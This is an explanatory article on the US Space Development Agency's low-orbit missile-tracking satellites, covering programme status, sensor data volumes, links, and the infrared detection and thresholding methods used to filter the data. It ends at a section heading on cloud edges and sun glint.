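# Missile-Tracking Satellites in Low Earth Orbit and the Algorithms That Filter Their Data

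## Why missile tracking is moving to hundreds of low-orbit satellites

Missile-tracking satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of rockets and of fast objects in the atmosphere. The United States has operated them since 1970, mostly in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and can observe one region continuously. The country is now adding hundreds of smaller satellites in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km. The Space Development Agency, which was founded in 2019 and became part of the US Space Force in 2022, buys them in generations called tranches. Its infrared satellites make up the Tracking Layer, and a Transport Layer of communications satellites relays their data by laser and radio.

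Hundreds of satellites produce more images than people could inspect in the minutes a missile is in flight, so software sorts them first. It separates the few points of heat that may be a missile from clouds, sunlight and fires, joins those points into a path, and sends a short message instead of the images.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reports in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) that the planned constellation would have 300 to 500 satellites or more and cost nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. Very little of the Tracking Layer has flown. At the end of November 2026, the public evidence from orbit came from eight demonstration satellites and two more that belong to another agency, so statements about how the full constellation will perform are plans or calculations.

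### Plumes and gliders

Every warm object radiates in the infrared, and a hotter one radiates more, at shorter wavelengths. Wien's law gives the peak wavelength in micrometres as about 2,900 divided by the temperature in kelvins. The ground, at about 290 K, peaks near 10 micrometres, while a surface at 1,000 K peaks near 2.9. The hotter surface also gives off about 140 times as much power per square metre as the ground, because radiated power grows with the fourth power of temperature.

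A rocket plume is a large cloud of hot exhaust, brightest at the wavelengths at which hot water vapour and carbon dioxide radiate. It is easy to see, but it disappears when the motor burns out. A computer can still work out the rest of a ballistic missile's flight from the first part, because after burnout the missile coasts along an arc largely fixed by gravity.

The extrapolation fails for a hypersonic glide vehicle. A rocket lifts it, so the launch shows up like any other, but the vehicle then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. It turns as it glides, which makes it hard to predict from its early path where it will come down. The air heats its skin, and the Tracking Layer's sensors are supposed to follow that heat, but a glider is small and much dimmer than a rocket plume. GAO notes that Russia and China have both demonstrated hypersonic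 missiles, and says the programme is needed partly because such weapons are difficult to detect and track with existing satellites.

Ground radar cannot fill the gap, because the Earth's curvature hides low-flying missiles until they are close. A ballistic warhead at an altitude of 1,000 km comes over a sea-level radar's horizon about 3,700 km away, but a glider at 50 km does so only about 800 km away. At five times the speed of sound (roughly 1.6 km per second), the glider covers that distance in little more than eight minutes. Dahlgren's *Getting on Track*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that defeating such missiles will take elevated sensors, on aircraft or satellites. L3Harris and Lockheed Martin, which both build Tracking Layer satellites, helped fund the study, but the horizon limit follows from geometry and does not depend on the study's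 findings.

The required quality of satellite data depends on its use. Warning means telling commanders that a missile has been launched, from where, and roughly which way it is heading. It has to be quick, continuous and very rarely wrong, but it can be imprecise. One satellite can locate a launch because its line of sight to a missile on the pad meets the ground at the launch point.

Tracking requires the missile's position and velocity throughout its flight. A single line of sight is not enough for this, because the missile could be anywhere along it. Guiding an interceptor, which the military calls fire control, requires the same quantities with smaller errors and less delay. A glider at 1.6 km per second moves 16 km in ten seconds. If it turns in that time, a prediction based on data from before the turn may send the interceptor to a place where its sensor cannot find the target.

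### High orbits and low ones

Dim targets are easier to detect from a lower orbit. The radiation a sensor receives from a target falls with the square of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 km above a glider receives about 1,300 times as much of its heat as the same sensor would at 36,000 km. When the glider is near the edge of the low satellite's view, about 3,700 km away, the sensor still receives about 100 times as much. Each pixel also covers a smaller patch of the Earth, so it picks up less background radiation along with the target's heat.

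A satellite in low orbit has less of the Earth in view than one in a higher orbit. From a height h, the fraction of the Earth's surface above a satellite's horizon is h / 2(R + h), where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. This fraction is 42 per cent from geosynchronous orbit and just under 7 per cent from 1,000 km. A low satellite also doesn't stay over one area. At 1,000 km it completes an orbit in about 105 minutes (GAO's figure of about 90 fits a height nearer 300 km), and the point directly beneath it moves over the ground at more than 6 km per second.

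According to GAO, one low-orbit satellite can observe a given area for only about ten minutes. This is roughly consistent with the geometry. A satellite that passes straight overhead is above the horizon for about 17 minutes, but it is higher than 17 degrees for only about ten of them. At lower angles, it has to view the area through a long, slanting path through the atmosphere. Another satellite then has to take over, so continuous global coverage requires many satellites and considerable coordination between them, whereas a handful in geosynchronous orbit can cover most of the globe.

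Using hundreds of satellites makes the system somewhat more resilient. GAO describes the geosynchronous satellites as high-value targets, few in number and effectively stationary, at a time when China is developing directed-energy and other anti-satellite weapons. Losing one satellite out of hundreds would do much less harm, but having many satellites does not protect against a fault they all share.

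Low satellites also wear out sooner. Those in the Tracking Layer are designed to last five years, so the agency must keep buying replacements. The agency sees this partly as an advantage because each replacement can carry newer technology.

The Pentagon is not giving up the higher orbits. GAO's list of US systems, as of January 2026, runs as follows.

| System | Orbit | Satellites | First launch |
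|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program | Geosynchronous | More than 20 | 1970 |
| Space Based Infrared System | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 10, including sensors on host satellites | 2011 |
| Next Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 4 | Planned for 2026 |
| Resilient Missile Warning/Missile Tracking | Medium | 24 to 36 (estimate) | Planned for 2026 |
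| Space Development Agency, Tranches 1 to 3 | Low | 616 (estimate), Tracking and Transport together | 2025 |

Satellites in highly elliptical orbits serve the polar regions, where they can linger. Medium orbit is a compromise between distance and coverage, and the Space Force wants to use it for much the same work that the Tracking Layer does. Airforce Technology's *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* describes the programme's aim as detecting and continuously following ballistic missiles and hypersonic gliders from several orbits at once. In April 2026 the Space Force gave Kratos, a US defence company, a $446.8 million contract for the programme's ground system. Dahlgren also favours a mix of orbits over reliance on one.

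### One launch, from pixel to track

GAO describes the chain the agency plans for Tranche 1, its first operational generation. Suppose a booster carrying a glider launches within view of one tracking satellite.

Most of these satellites carry a wide field-of-view sensor, which covers a large area and needs no cue from an operator or another sensor about where or when to look. A grid of pixels turns infrared light into electrical signals, and a processor on the satellite searches each image for pixels that exceed a threshold. Such a pixel, or a group of them, is a *detection*. Many detections have nothing to do with missiles, because sunlight on the edge of a cloud or a fire on the ground can also exceed the threshold. Engineers call this background signal *clutter*. The satellite's speed makes clutter harder to remove because the scene shifts across the pixels between images.

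The booster produces a detection in image after image, each a little further along. The processor has to work out which detections come from the same object, a step called *association*, though military texts often call it correlation. The joined detections form a *two-dimensional track*, a path across one satellite's field of view. The track contains the object's direction, its motion through the image and its brightness, but not its distance.

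The satellite puts the track into a standard message and sends it to the ground, either directly or by laser through other satellites. Software there forwards the two-dimensional track to military users and also tries to match it with tracks from other satellites tracking the same missile from different angles, which is association again, now between satellites. The software then combines the matched tracks into a single estimate, a step called *fusion*. The result is a *three-dimensional track*, with a position and a velocity in space. If the software mistakenly matches tracks of two different missiles, fusion will still produce a position, but an incorrect one.

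When the booster burns out, the signal drops. If the sensors can still pick out the heated glider, the satellites continue the track, each handing it to the next as it moves out of range. The track can also show where to point a medium field-of-view sensor, which covers a smaller area with higher accuracy and which the agency intends for missile defence. In January 2026, however, GAO found that the agency and its contractors had yet to demonstrate timely and accurate tracks of either kind for hypersonic threats.

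### What the demonstrators did

Tranche 0, the demonstration generation, put 27 satellites in orbit in three launches between April 2023 and February 2024. Eight of them were tracking satellites, supplied by SpaceX and L3Harris. A 28th satellite, built for communications, stayed on the ground as a test bed. According to the Space Development Agency, all eight tracking satellites carry wide field-of-view sensors, and most of the tranche flies at 1,000 km in two orbital planes.

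Eight satellites leave long gaps in coverage. In April, Albon (2024) reported in *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test* that the satellites were collecting and transmitting data but had not yet been in the right position during a missile launch. An agency official told GAO that Tranche 0 later tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight and into its final phase.

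That shows that a sensor in low orbit can keep a missile in view, but it shows much less about the chain described above. In Tranche 0, an operator used a script to cue the satellite to record for ten minutes, and the raw recording took days to reach the ground. The closest thing to a test of combined views came in August 2025, when, according to the Space Development Agency (2026), satellites from both makers and in more than one orbital plane collected data on the same live-fire test.

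The other two satellites, called the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS), belong to the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops interceptors and their sensors. They shared a rocket with the last four Tranche 0 tracking satellites on 14 February 2024, according to the Space Development Agency's *News Releases*. *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* (Albon, 2024) reports that the HBTSS satellites tracked a hypersonic flight for the first time four months later. The target was the first flight of the Missile Defense Agency's own hypersonic testbed, so its staff could know in advance when and where to look, which nobody would know in a real attack.

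### The satellites on order

The operational tranches are far larger.

| Tranche | Tracking Layer satellites | Builders | Launch, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | L3Harris, Northrop Grumman | First half of 2027, on an unofficial list |
| 2 | 54 | L3Harris, Lockheed Martin, Sierra Space | To begin by April 2027 |
| 3, first order | 72 | L3Harris, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Rocket Lab | Fiscal year 2029 |
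| 3, accelerated order | 36 | L3Harris, Sierra Space | Available by the end of 2028 |

Tranche 1's 28 tracking satellites are spread over four planes of seven. GAO reports that the seven satellites in each plane are to form a complete ring with a constant connection to the ground. Fewer would probably not work, because the laser beams between neighbours would pass deep in the atmosphere. With seven evenly spaced satellites at 1,000 km, a beam passes about 270 km above the Earth's surface, but with six it would pass only 12 km up. Raytheon was to build a fifth plane to improve coverage of the Indo-Pacific, but within a year it asked to end the contract because it had underestimated the work. Four further satellites with medium field-of-view sensors will test missile defence, which is why some sources count 158 satellites in all of Tranche 1 and others 154.

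The share of fire-control sensors grows from one tranche to the next. In Tranche 2, The Journal of Space Commerce's *Three Companies Awarded SDA Contracts* lists 16 wide field-of-view satellites among the 18 from each builder, which leaves six of the 54 for other purposes. ExecutiveBiz's *Sierra Space Reaches Early Production Milestone on SDA Tranche 2 Tracking Layer* mentions satellites designed to support fire-control-quality tracking data. In the first Tranche 3 order, the Space Development Agency (2025) assigned half the payloads to missile defence. The accelerated order followed in July 2026 to support Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration plans for the United States. It includes 18 satellites that the agency describes as similar to HBTSS. FOO Fighter, a separate group of eight satellites, is to demonstrate fire control from orbit.

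The four orders total 190 tracking satellites. The 72 satellites cost about $3.5 billion and the 36 about $1.75 billion, or nearly $49 million each in both cases. The agency puts the average cost of a Transport Layer satellite at about $14 million. Keeping 190 satellites with five-year lives in orbit means replacing 38 a year, which at Tranche 3 prices would cost almost $1.9 billion annually, excluding launches and the communications satellites. This is a rough calculation, but there is no authoritative figure. GAO found that the Defense Department does not know the lifetime cost of missile warning and tracking from low orbit because it has never made a reliable estimate. The figure of nearly $35 billion covers planned spending on the whole architecture through fiscal year 2029, of which the department had committed nearly $11 billion by January 2026.

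### What is in orbit

As far as public records show, none of those 190 satellites had reached orbit by the end of November 2026. The agency had carried out four Tranche 1 launches of 21 satellites each, and all 84 satellites belong to the Transport Layer. Official announcements confirm this for the first three launches. The Space Development Agency announced the September 2025 launch, and Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, announced those of October 2025 and July 2026, the latter in *U.S. Space Force successfully launches additional Tranche 1 satellites*. The evidence for the fourth launch, on 10 October 2026, is press coverage. *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military* (Wall, 2026) counts 84 of the planned 126 communications satellites as launched, and ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*, which draws on the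 agency's own announcement, gives the same total.

The date of the first Tracking Layer launch is less certain. OutRocket's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*, an entry in an unofficial launch list, puts the launch of seven satellites in the first half of 2027. It also lists five tracking launches, but 28 satellites at seven per rocket need only four, so the entry may be outdated and still include Raytheon's cancelled orbital plane.

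The tracking launches have already been delayed more than once. The Department of Defense's *Space Development Agency Makes Awards for 28 Satellites to Build Tranche 1*, which announced the contracts, gave April 2025 as their start date. In September 2025 the agency still expected them in early 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2025). By then, supply problems had delayed the whole tranche by a year. The agency stopped launching again after the October 2025 launch, for what its director called a "strategic pause" in Defense Daily's *Next SDA Tranche 1 Launches Likely In May Or June, Director Says*. He told Breaking Defense (2026) that the agency wanted to fix problems before the next set of launches.

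L3Harris, one of the two builders, finished all 16 of its Tranche 1 infrared payloads early in 2026, according to its *When Missiles Move at 5X the Speed of Sound, Timing Is Everything* (2026), so a sensor shortage does not seem to be the cause of the delay, at least there. In March 2026 the agency still planned to have the tranche ready for early use by early 2027. If the first tracking satellites launch only in the first half of 2027, early use will at first mean communications, with missile tracking to follow. Tranche 2 is due to start launching at about the same time, so two generations of tracking satellites may go through their first checks in orbit together.

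The Space Force launched two classified missions from California in November 2026 and has not said what they carried, which leaves a gap in the public record. *SpaceX launches 2nd mystery mission for US Space Force in 6-day span* (Wall, 2026) reports that some experts suspect the missions carried satellites for following potential targets around the world.

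## How much data the sensors produce and where it is cut down

The raw output of a group of infrared sensors is the product of four numbers:

data rate = pixels × bits per pixel × frames per second × sensors

A frame is one complete image, and the bits per pixel determine how many levels of brightness the sensor can record. For the Tracking Layer, only the number of satellites is well documented. The Space Development Agency's *Tracking Layer Fact Sheet* (2024) describes a shortwave infrared sensor that images the whole visible disc of the Earth, but it gives no pixel count, frame rate or data rate. GAO reports that the detector arrays get larger from Tranche 0 to Tranche 2, but doesn't give their sizes. The sensors' sensitivity and the software's thresholds also seem to be unpublished, which is unsurprising because an adversary could use them to work out how dim a missile must be to go undetected.

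### A notional constellation

Any estimate of the total therefore needs assumed values. This example assumes 100 satellites, each with one sensor of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels, 14 bits per pixel and 10 frames a second. Each satellite then produces 16.8 million × 14 × 10 bits, or about 2.35 gigabits, every second. All 100 produce about 235 gigabits a second, or 2.5 petabytes (2.5 million gigabytes) a day. These figures do not describe any actual satellite.

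The values are plausible. Infrared arrays of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels exist, and the main camera of NASA's Roman Space Telescope uses 18 of them. The frame rate also fits the satellite's motion. From 1,000 km up, the Earth's disc is about 120 degrees across. If 4,096 pixels spanned that angle evenly, a pixel pointed straight down would cover about half a kilometre of ground. The satellite passes over the ground at more than 6 km per second, so the scene directly below shifts by slightly more than one pixel in a tenth of a second.

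Changing one assumption at a time gives the following totals.

| Assumption changed | One satellite, gigabits a second | Constellation, gigabits a second | Constellation, petabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 235 | 2.5 |
| 2,048 × 2,048 pixels | 0.59 | 59 | 0.6 |
| 8,192 × 8,192 pixels | 9.4 | 940 | 10.1 |
| 1 frame a second | 0.23 | 23 | 0.25 |
| 30 frames a second | 7.0 | 705 | 7.6 |
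| 12 bits per pixel | 2.0 | 201 | 2.2 |
| 16 bits per pixel | 2.7 | 268 | 2.9 |
| Two sensors on each satellite | 4.7 | 470 | 5.1 |
| 28 satellites, as in Tranche 1 | 2.35 | 66 | 0.7 |
| 190 satellites, as ordered so far | 2.35 | 446 | 4.8 |

The pixel count and the frame rate affect the data rate far more than the number of bits per pixel does. Using the low value for all three gives about 50 megabits a second per satellite, and using the high values gives 32 gigabits a second, more than 600 times as much. Lossless compression might halve these figures. Stronger compression would reduce them further, but it discards small differences in brightness, and a faint target may show up only as such a difference.

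The number of sensors per satellite is uncertain too. I-Connect007 lists a March 2025 announcement that Teledyne had delivered its 100th infrared detector for the Tracking Layer. That is about one detector for each tracking satellite the agency had ordered by then in Tranches 0 to 2, but some detectors may be spares, and others may sit side by side in one sensor. Developers told GAO that large arrays are hard to manufacture and that smaller ones can be stitched together instead, though the joins leave gaps in coverage.

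The Commercially Hosted Infrared Payload (CHIRP), an older US Air Force experiment, provides a check on the scale. It produced more than 300 terabytes of data in 27 months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The sensor rode on a commercial communications satellite in geosynchronous orbit from September 2011. Its large-format array watched a quarter of the Earth continuously, and an analysis centre in California received the data (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2011). The sensor was designed for one year, but SatNews (2013) reports that the Air Force extended the contract three times.

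CHIRP's data averaged about 34 megabits a second, one seventieth of the notional satellite's rate. A notional satellite would produce 300 terabytes in 12 days, and the whole constellation would take under three hours. Part of the gap comes from CHIRP's geosynchronous orbit, where the scene hardly moves beneath the satellite, so the sensor can take images less often. CHIRP may also not have recorded all the time. Still, its average is much nearer the bottom of the range than the middle, so the base case could be several times too high.

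Covering the Earth from low orbit also produces more data because it takes more satellites. GAO cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 72 satellites in low orbit cover the Earth about as well as four in geosynchronous orbit. If every satellite carried the same sensor running at the same frame rate, the low-orbit group would produce 18 times as much data.

### What the links can carry

According to the Space Development Agency, the tracking satellites have a Ka-band radio link directly to the ground and laser terminals that can send processed and unprocessed data to other satellites or to optical ground stations. The agency's fact sheet doesn't list the capacity of these links. SatNews' *Space-Based Optical Communications Scale to 10 Gbps* (2026) reports that space laser links are now reaching 10 gigabits a second. A link of that speed could carry the raw output of four notional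 satellites, or of one if we assume a more cautious 2.5 gigabits a second.

But most links would have to carry more than one satellite's data. Suppose that one satellite in a Tranche 1 ring of seven is in contact with the ground and the other six pass their images around the ring to it. It would receive the output of three satellites, about 7 gigabits a second, from each side, and would have to send down the images of all seven, more than 16 gigabits a second. A 10-gigabit-a-second laser could carry the data between satellites but could not send all of it to the ground, and thick cloud blocks laser links to the ground.

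All this assumes a working laser network, and in 2026 the agency did not yet have one. *Space Development Agency's first satellites demo key capabilities* (Albon, September 2024) reported that two Tranche 0 satellites built by SpaceX had exchanged data by laser. By July 2025, according to GAO, only SpaceX and York Space Systems had linked their satellites to another maker's, and both used Tesat terminals. The five Tranche 1 satellite contracts rely on other terminal suppliers, none of which had yet made a link in orbit, though one contractor also uses Tesat.

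Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) reports that the laser network was still switched off when Tranche 1 reached 63 communications satellites in orbit. It lists delays in contacting ground stations among the faults behind the nine-month pause in launches.

The Space Force is building a second network, the Space Data Network Backbone, for which SpaceX won a $2.29 billion contract in May 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Air Force Fast-Tracks Space Data Network Backbone* (2026) quotes an announcement of 21 November that cites "three successful launches in two weeks" and promises regional service within the year. The announcement does not identify the launches, so it is unclear whether they include that month's classified missions.

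The two networks cannot yet exchange data by laser. SpaceX's terminals and the agency's follow different standards, according to UA.News' *US Space Force considers 12–13 translator satellites*, which relays a report by Breaking Defense. The Space Force is considering 12 or 13 satellites to translate between them, and this change to the architecture could cost up to $1 billion. A newer version of the agency's standard might allow some direct links, but no satellite on order uses it.

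### From images to events

The satellites can avoid most of this traffic by sending less data. The next table shows the notional constellation's data at each stage of processing. The first row follows from the assumptions above, while the others depend on further guesses, which are given in the second column.

| Stage | What remains | One satellite | 100 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 168 million pixel values a second, 14 bits each | 2.35 gigabits a second | 235 gigabits a second |
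| Detections | 1 pixel in 100,000, with 200 bits for its time, position and brightness | 340 kilobits a second | 34 megabits a second |
| Two-dimensional tracks | 20 at any time, updated every second, 1,000 bits each | 20 kilobits a second | 2 megabits a second |
| Messages | The same tracks in a standard format, 2,000 bits each | 40 kilobits a second | 4 megabits a second |
| Displayed events | 220 a day for the whole system, 10 kilobytes each | – | 200 bits a second on average |

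**Detections.** The threshold removes all but one part in 7,000 of the data, and no later step on the satellite removes nearly as much. The amount left depends heavily on where engineers set the threshold. If one pixel in 1,000 exceeded it, each satellite would have to handle 34 megabits of detections a second, as much as CHIRP's average raw output. Many kinds of clutter could exceed it. Besides clouds and fires, Aerospace America's *L3Harris, Leidos scaling up infrared sensor technology for SDA missile tracking satellites* lists volcanoes, cities, lightning and sunlight on the sea.

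**Tracks and messages.** Joining detections into tracks reduces the data again, because the processor can drop detections that fit no path. Packing a track into a standard message adds some data back, since the message must also include an address, a time and the identity of the satellite. Even so, a ring of seven satellites would send down only 280 kilobits a second, which any of the links above could carry and which is about one sixty-thousandth of what its raw images would require.

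According to GAO, messages sent to the ground first reach a system supplied by the satellite's builder, which relays them to a common system for all builders. Connecting the two systems has been difficult. Representatives of General Dynamics, the ground contractor, compared the result to different companies laying railway tracks that did not meet. By October 2025, the agency had not finished reviewing whether the ground system was ready.

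The 100 satellites would hold 2,000 two-dimensional tracks at any time, but many would be duplicates because about seven satellites are above the horizon at any point on Earth. The tracks would therefore come from roughly 300 objects. Most of these would have to be lasting heat sources, such as gas flares, that software keeps off the warning display.

The public figures for how many events are left come from the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the current geosynchronous generation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reports that the Air Force used it to detect and track 8,000 infrared events in 2014 and more than 7,000 between January and August 2015, including explosions, fires and plane crashes as well as missiles. The daily rate rose by about 30 per cent, from about 22 in 2014 to 29 in 2015, although CSIS calls the growth of the system's work on events other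 than missiles exponential. The table's figure of 220 a day is ten times the 2014 rate, to allow for more sensitive satellites and for the decade since.

### On the satellite or on the ground

GAO notes that the older satellites send their raw data to the ground, where computers sort it. Tranche 0 ended up working in much the same way, but far more slowly. Its scripted ten-minute recordings took days to arrive because it had no working laser network and only two ground stations.

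At the notional rate, ten minutes of images come to 176 gigabytes. Sending them over a radio link at an assumed 100 megabits a second would take almost four hours of contact, or about 24 ten-minute passes. Two ground stations might together offer ten useful passes a day, so sending a single recording would take more than two days, and longer if other data had to share the link.

The agency had planned to use Tranche 0 to learn how much processing to do on the satellites and how much on the ground. But a contractor responsible for the infrared sensor told GAO that, to keep to the launch schedule, it had launched its satellites without the on-board processing software. The first satellite received the software in March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit. By then suppliers had taken orders for the materials for Tranches 1 and 2, so the contractor could no longer apply what it learned to the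 design of those tranches.

Tranche 1 is supposed to reverse the arrangement. Its satellites are meant to send down finished tracks continuously, and raw images only when the links have spare capacity. If an image is never sent down, no one can use it later to check what the software missed.

A recorder on the satellite allows a compromise between the two. L3Harris uses recorders from Mercury Systems on its tracking satellites in all four tranches, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Solid-State Data Recorders for SDA’s Tranche 3 Tracking Layer Satellites*. In principle, a satellite could send its track at once, keep the raw images for a while and later transmit those around an interesting event. The satellite would soon have to overwrite most of the images, because the notional ones take up 1.85 terabytes per orbit and about 25 terabytes per day.

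Processing on the ground lets engineers use larger computers, replace them, and run new software on old images. A satellite's processor has to survive radiation and run on limited power, and nobody can replace it after launch. Engineers can update its software in orbit, as the late upload showed, but only within what the hardware can run.

On-board processing must also keep a satellite operating on its own when it loses its connection. Raytheon, which withdrew from Tranche 1, told GAO that it had not foreseen how much software this requires.

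Even satellites that form their own tracks may depend on the ground to distribute them. In 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that GAO had warned that laser terminals from different makers might not work together. Agency officials said that in that case they might have to process the tracking data on the ground and send the result back up to the Transport Layer for distribution, which could delay warnings.

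### Whether volume forces automation

For missile tracking, the need for speed is a better reason to automate than the growing number of satellites, which is the reason officials often give. Chris Scolese, then director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, gives both reasons in Defense One's *NRO, Awash in Satellites and Their Data, Hopes AI Can Help*. He says that his agency has to develop new tools because it is going from tens of satellites to hundreds and users want their data as quickly as possible.

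The amount of data alone would not rule out human viewers. A 4K computer screen has 8.3 million pixels, so two screens could show the full image from one notional sensor, and the constellation's 100 satellites would need 200 screens. With one viewer per satellite, and five people to fill each post around the clock, the constellation would need about 500 viewers, which a programme of this size could afford.

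People looking at the raw images would see very little. At the notional resolution, a distant missile occupies one pixel out of 16.8 million. Fourteen bits record 16,384 levels of brightness, but an ordinary screen shows only 256 levels of grey, so a faint target would usually look the same as its surroundings unless software enhanced the image first. The first stage of sorting therefore needs a machine, even for a single satellite. It does not need artificial intelligence in the current sense, because comparing a pixel with a threshold takes only simple arithmetic.

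Link capacity affects where the sorting happens. If the links could carry every image, the same software could run on the ground, as it does for the older satellites. Faster laser links would therefore weaken the case for processing on board, but people would not do any more of the sorting.

Large volumes of data take longer to send over a slow link, and a track that arrives hours late is useless against a missile that flies for minutes. Suppliers give this as their reason for processing data in orbit. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Leidos to provide infrared sensing payloads for Sierra Space SDA missile-tracking satellites* describes the on-board processing in Leidos's infrared payloads as a way to get tracking data to missile defence users sooner. This is a supplier's account of its own product, but the arithmetic for Tranche 0 supports the point.

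The number of possible pairings also grows faster than the data. With 168 detections in each notional image, there are about 28,000 ways to pair a detection in one image with a detection in the next, and a new set of pairs arrives ten times a second. Over ten images, the number of possible sequences is about 2 × 10²². Between satellites, 2,000 tracks make two million pairs. Doubling the number of satellites would double the data but quadruple the pairs. Software can quickly rule out most pairs because the object would have had to move impossibly fast or because the lines of sight do not meet, but a person could not check even the rest in time.

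Automated filtering of missile-warning data predates the low-orbit satellites. SBIRS images the Earth every 10 seconds, according to CSIS, or 8,640 times a day. At 22 events a day, that is about one new event for every 400 images, and computers in the ground centres did the first sorting. Onboard processing dates back at least to the 1990s, when engineers fitted detection and tracking for a missile-surveillance sensor onto a single radiation-hardened circuit board. The Tracking Layer moves an existing kind of automation into orbit and adds many more tracks to match between satellites.

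Data volume justifies automatic filtering least at the end of the chain. At the 2014 rate of 22 events a day, one analyst could look at each event, and even 220 a day would leave six and a half minutes for each. But the hours that matter most are those when many missiles are launched together. CSIS reports that in January 2020 SBIRS detected more than a dozen Iranian missiles aimed at US personnel in Iraq. A salvo of 200, roughly the size of Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024, would equal nine days of events at the 2014 rate. If all 200 were launched within ten minutes, 20 analysts would have to work in parallel to give each launch one minute.

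## Detecting a faint heat source against a moving Earth

A satellite that sends down tracks instead of images has to find the missile on its own. The processor cannot just pick out the brightest pixels, because a sunlit cloud can be brighter than a glider. It first corrects each image, lines it up with earlier ones, removes the background and filters the remainder for small moving points, and then applies a detection threshold. If the remainder were random noise, a slightly higher threshold would remove nearly all false detections with little loss of sensitivity. Clutter is the hard part of the problem because clouds and sunlight do not behave like random noise.

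### Preparing the image

Each pixel responds to light slightly differently. It has an offset, the value it gives in the dark, and a gain, the amount its value rises for a given amount of light. The processor corrects for these differences by subtracting the offset and dividing by the gain, but some pixels are too noisy for this to help. *Technical Note* (2018), which describes an attempt to detect an asteroid from the imaging satellite SkySat-3, reports that about one in 1,000 pixels in detectors like SkySat-3's has two to three times the average noise. At that rate, the notional sensor would have about 16,800 such pixels, although SkySat-3 used a visible-light detector and infrared arrays may differ.

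Hot pixels, which are bright even without any light, are a particular problem on a moving satellite. A hot pixel stays in one place on the detector while the ground moves past, so once software has aligned the images with the ground, the hot pixel appears to move over the Earth at more than 6 km per second. The SkySat-3 team used this difference in motion to tell hot pixels from stars. Many hot pixels were brighter than the stars in its images, but the stars shifted slightly as the spacecraft shook and the hot pixels did not.

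**Aligning the images.** The ground directly below the notional satellite shifts by about 1.2 pixels between images. The processor has to estimate and undo this shift, including any small pointing errors. *Sub-Pixel Affine Registration of Space Debris Images* (2026) reports a mean error below half a pixel on five sets of real debris images, some of them taken in orbit, and notes that a spacecraft has to align images within a fixed time and with little computing power. The SkySat-3 team also got to within half a pixel, using one bright star as a reference. An error of that size is acceptable against a black sky, which contains little to misalign, but far too large against a cloud edge.

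To subtract the background at a pixel, the processor can estimate it from neighbouring pixels in the same image or from earlier images of the same patch of ground. *Dim Small Target Detection and Tracking* (2024) explains that filters using neighbouring pixels rely on the background being continuous, so that anything small and abrupt stands out. The subtraction is never exact. *Multidimensional Digital Filters for Point-Target Detection in Cluttered Infrared Scenes* (2014) tested such a filter on a distant aircraft in front of clouds. The filter removed some of the aircraft's signal and left traces of the clouds, but it removed more of the clouds than of the aircraft, so the contrast improved.

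The optics blur a distant missile into a small round spot. A filter can multiply the pixels in each neighbourhood of the image by the shape of that spot and add up the products, which gives a high value where the shapes match. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) describes small targets as fading evenly in all directions from a bright centre, whereas clutter usually has a direction, as an edge does.

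Motion also helps, but it takes several images to detect. A glider flying at 1.6 km per second, 50 km up and directly below the satellite, moves only about a third of a pixel against the ground between images.

### Setting the threshold

The usual measure of how well a target stands out is the signal-to-clutter ratio:

SCR = |μₜ − μ_b| / σ_b

Here μₜ is the average brightness of the target's pixels, and μ_b and σ_b are the average and standard deviation of the brightness of the pixels around it. According to Bouwmans and colleagues, researchers generally call a target dim when its SCR is below 3.

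A fixed threshold would produce very few detections over calm ocean and a flood of them over broken cloud. Engineers therefore often use a constant-false-alarm-rate rule, which adjusts the threshold to the surroundings. The processor declares a detection when

x > μ_b + kσ_b

where x is the brightness of the pixel under test and k is the number of standard deviations by which it has to exceed its surroundings. If the background varies like Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, the value of k fixes the probability of a false alarm:

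P_FA = Q(k)

Q(k) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than k standard deviations above its centre. A target that fills one pixel adds its own signal to the noise, so the chance of detecting it in a single image is

P_D = Q(k − SCR)

The notional sensor tests 168 million pixels a second. The table shows what different thresholds would mean in Gaussian noise.

| False-alarm probability per pixel per image | Threshold k | False detections a second, one satellite | False detections a day, 100 satellites | Chance of detection per image at SCR 5 | At SCR 7 |
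|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 1,680 | 14 billion | 77% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 168 | 1.4 billion | 60% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 17 | 145 million | 42% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 1.7 | 14 million | 27% | 92% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.00 | 0.17 | 1.4 million | 16% | 84% |

With a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the constellation produces 1.4 billion false detections a day. Lowering the probability to one in a billion cuts this to 1.4 million a day, or about one every six seconds per satellite.

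The loss in detections is fairly small for a bright target and large for a dim one. At an SCR of 3, the chance of detection falls from 4 per cent per image to about 0.1 per cent. At ten images a second, detections drop from one every two or three seconds to roughly one a minute.

Raising k from 4.75 to 6 means a target must be 26 per cent brighter to have the same 50 per cent chance of detection. Because the signal falls with the square of the distance, the satellite would lose only about 11 per cent of its range. If the noise really were Gaussian, most engineers would readily accept that loss. They could also leave the threshold low and discard most false detections in the next step, since random ones rarely line up over several images.

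### Cloud edges, sun glint and shaking

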